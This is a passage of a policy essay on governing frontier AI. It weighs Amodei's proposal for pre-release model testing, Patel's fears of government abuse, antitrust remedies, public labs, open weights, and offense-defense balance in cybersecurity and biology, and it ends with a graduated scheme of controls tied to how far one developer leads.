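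Thompson agrees with much of this. He wrote in Stratechery that the answer to AI surveillance is new laws and stronger oversight, not an executive's veto. But this requires the government to restrain itself. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it did not become law. Patel replies that nothing else will work once every government can find a willing supplier.

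### Testing models and checking companies

Amodei also wants the government to test models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes. He assumes that several companies will build dangerous models and that market pressure will not make all of them careful. His rule would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified outside evaluator would test each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the release or reverse it. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

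Aviation shows how such a system can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Private evaluators who depended on Anthropic or OpenAI for business would face pressure like that on Boeing's employees. The government could reduce it by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fee, although Amodei does not discuss this.

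Patel fears the opposite failure, a regulator that declares models dangerous when it suits the president. He warns that officials could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" and especially "autonomy risk," which they could apply to any model that refuses an order to prosecute the president's enemies or violate the Constitution. He notes that the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, so a law written for AI would be even more tempting to misuse. But he concedes that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies that want to be careful but fear losing ground, and he admits that he does not know how to design it safely.

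Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks, require an outside assessment, and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits only partly answer Patel. Evaluators can test fairly objectively whether a model can attack a network or help somebody make a pathogen. Loss of control is much vaguer, and officials could use it in the way Patel describes. Congress could reduce this danger by specifying in the law that a model refusing an illegal order is not evidence of a loss of control.

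The requirement for an outside assessment may matter more than the list of risks. In the June dispute over Fable, an evaluator would have had to examine both the Commerce Department's security concern and Anthropic's reply that the flaws were minor. The assessment might have spared Anthropic the shutdown or shown that the government was right.

External rules can also fail because people inside a company hide what they are doing. Amodei therefore wants AI companies to have more separation of power than ordinary firms, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. The trustees, who hold no shares in the company, choose some of its directors. But OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to remove Altman in 2023 and failed within days because employees and investors sided with him. A trust would face the same pressure, and its powers come only from the company's own documents. Lawmakers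 could make such checks harder to abolish by writing them into the license of any company above the testing threshold.

### Keeping several developers in business

Antitrust law can block mergers between developers and punish a company that excludes rivals, but American law does not forbid a monopoly won by making a better product. Antitrust enforcement is also slow, and a lead in AI could become permanent before a court rules. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not rule against the company until August 2024.

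An older case suggests a more useful remedy. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, most of them without charge, which let other companies build on its laboratories' work. A court might similarly make a dominant AI developer share older models. Antitrust law can also hinder safety efforts. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a prosecutor might see competitors conspiring to restrict output. A law permitting such agreements under public supervision would remove that obstacle.

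Governments can create their own AI developers. Schneier on Security notes that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. The main objection is cost. Congress spends $200 billion on all research, according to the essay, and the AI industry's yearly investment was approaching five times that. A public lab can do useful work for much less, and its models need not serve advertisers. But it would be unlikely to restrain a private leader unless the government spent about as much as the largest companies.

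Open weights spread AI more cheaply, since one developer pays for the training and everybody can use the result. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that this is enough to spread power, because the frontier companies may keep a performance advantage and people need capital to profit from a free model. The paper proposes that writers, scientists and other producers of information negotiate jointly with AI companies over payment and over how the companies may use the resulting models. Together, the producers would in effect become another supplier with the power to refuse. Antitrust law might treat them as a cartel, so the paper asks regulators for an exemption. Companies could also rely on data they already have, though they would still need new research and news.

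Aschenbrenner accepts open weights for models a couple of years behind the frontier, which would spread the benefits after governments had time to prepare for the dangers. However, the best open-weight models in 2026 were only months behind.

### The costs of having many developers

Having many developers weakens any one company's power over the rest, but, as Patel admits, it also means that a company that slows down alone out of caution falls behind. Three developers might manage to agree on a common delay, but thirty probably could not, especially if some were in countries that did not trust each other.

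More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. The earlier calculation of how easily a government could find a willing supplier applies here too. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of releasing something catastrophic in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% with three developers and 33% with twenty.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that destroys civilization by default. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. He hypothesizes that some level of technology would almost certainly bring devastation unless humanity left the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes, no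 authority can make states cooperate on the gravest problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few will want to do harm.

Bostrom thinks general protection would require both much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI and human monitors watch for forbidden activity. He treats his hypothesis as a reason for these measures, but not a decisive one. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, he writes that the reason's strength is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This remedy is almost exactly what Patel fears, because a state able to stop every garage biologist could also stop every dissident, and a world government with that power would be a singleton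 with no rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply a narrower test. They would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favors attackers, they would restrict it when the harm could be catastrophic, and they consider the question open when the harm would be local. They believe AI favors attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. One of their examples is an attack on digital thermostats that switches them on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

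### Whether AI is the best defense against AI

Thompson draws the opposite conclusion from the spread of AI, arguing in Stratechery that more AI is safer than less. He thinks the rewards for building powerful models are too great for the technology to stay with a few responsible companies, and that because attackers will have AI, everyone else needs it for protection. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes his July call for looser cybersecurity restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which he made because American companies had become "dependent on China for their defenses."

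The events of 2026 support part of his argument. Large organizations recorded far more serious flaws after Anthropic gave Mythos to companies that maintain critical software, and defenders can fix the flaws they find. But these defenders benefited because attackers did not yet have the model. The episode supports giving defenders strong AI early, but is much weaker evidence for giving it to everyone at once.

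The Firefox experiment in October supports Hendrycks and his coauthors, because each published repair showed GLM-5.3 where to attack users who had not yet received it. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and the number of machines without it halves every *T* days. If an attack is ready after *A* days, the share of machines still exposed is 2^(−*A*/*T*), so more machines are exposed when attackers work faster.

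| How quickly owners install the fix | Exposed if the attack takes 14 days | Exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining machines each week | 25% | 91% |
| Half of the remaining machines each year | 97% | 99.8% |

Owners who update quickly used to be fairly safe, but fast attackers take away most of that advantage. Owners who update slowly were already exposed. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm shut down computers in British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The main change for slow updaters is that many more people can now carry out such an attack.

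Defensive AI can shorten some of these delays by finding flaws before attackers do, writing fixes, and testing them so that owners are willing to install them sooner. It cannot easily help a water plant that must run without interruption, or one whose software maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag" and report that it can last years or even decades. Thompson's claim is therefore more plausible for browsers and cloud services, whose makers can update them within days, than for old industrial equipment.

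Defense is harder in biology than in software. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. AI could speed up trials somewhat, and Amodei wants regulators to prepare for that, but people would still need to receive the vaccine while the disease was spreading. He thinks biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking because the attacker has a strong advantage. So the case for open models depends on which capability is involved. A developer that publishes weights cannot later withdraw only the dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to test for biological risks before release even if one accepts Thompson's argument about software.

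### Controls that tighten as a lead grows

Nobody knows yet whether one developer will dominate, so a government could write rules that change with the evidence. Patel's concession is a rule of this kind, although he does not say how anyone would measure the lead or who would act on the result. Amodei also expects stricter rules later, but he ties them to how dangerous the systems are. Either threshold could be met without the other, since ten companies could all have a model capable of designing a pathogen, or one company could be far ahead with a fairly harmless model.

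Banking regulators already use graduated rules. Each year they score the world's largest banks on measures such as size and how hard their services would be to replace, and banks with higher scores must hold more capital. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But that threshold measures only the scale of a model's training, so several equally matched developers could exceed it.

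Hadshar and Davidson come closer to proposing a rule about leads. To stop the leading project from gaining a decisive advantage, they suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. In early 2025, training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold. At that rate, tenfold growth takes log 10 / log 13.5 = 0.88 years, so the weights for sale would be about ten and a half months behind the best model.

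Most serious competitors are closer than that today, so they would have little reason to buy the older weights, and the rule would have little effect on the leader. It would start to matter if the leader got further ahead. If progress doubled in speed, a tenfold gap would correspond to only about five months, so a rule based on a ratio would allow the leader a shorter lead in calendar time just when months matter more. However, more organizations would then have powerful models. The government could limit sales to developers with good security, but it would then be choosing who was allowed to compete.

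These proposals could form a series of steps. No government has adopted such a scheme, and the table's triggers and division of authority are illustrative.

| What the measurements show | Control that applies | Who measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers close together | Amodei's tests and Patel's laws on use | Licensed outside evaluators | A regulator, with appeal to the courts |
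| One developer more than tenfold ahead in effective compute | Hadshar and Davidson's sales of access and older weights | A technical agency with access to unreleased models | The regulator, after two measurements agree |
| The gap keeps growing despite the sales | Public approval of each larger training run | The agency and evaluators from allied countries | An independent commission, with a court's consent |
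| Others cannot catch up, and the leader could seize power | Public control, divided among several institutions | Both groups, reporting to Congress | Congress, for a limited period |

Existing evaluators could do some of the measuring, but none is ideal. CAISI has tested models from several countries, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the controls on Fable. METR is independent of the government but needed Anthropic's permission to examine the company's research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public report. A measuring agency would need a legal right to inspect unreleased models and records of computing power. It should also be separate from whoever imposes the controls, so that an official who wanted to take over a company could not order a high score.

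Choosing who decides whether the threshold has been passed involves a similar conflict. A president could act quickly but would gain power by finding that it had been. Congress has more authority to take such a step but is much slower. A commission whose members served fixed terms might be a reasonable compromise, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several such bodies while their lawsuits continued. Requiring a court's consent for the most severe controls would add a check that the president could not remove by firing someone.

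Measurement error is another reason to proceed in steps. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup had such a wide range that, if a law triggered a government takeover at exactly a twofold speedup, whether the takeover happened would depend largely on luck. Weak evidence can justify mild and reversible controls, but a takeover should require several measurements that agree.

But waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the leader's advantage doubled in the last two months, so a commission that met every quarter might miss the doubling entirely. Congress would therefore have to authorize the early steps in advance and require monthly measurements once research began to accelerate.

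The law would also have to specify which rivals count. A Chinese developer three months behind an American company might keep that company from dominating the world, but it could do little to protect Americans from a coup at home. A threshold meant to protect American democracy would have to compare the leading developer with others whose models American courts, agencies and citizens could use.
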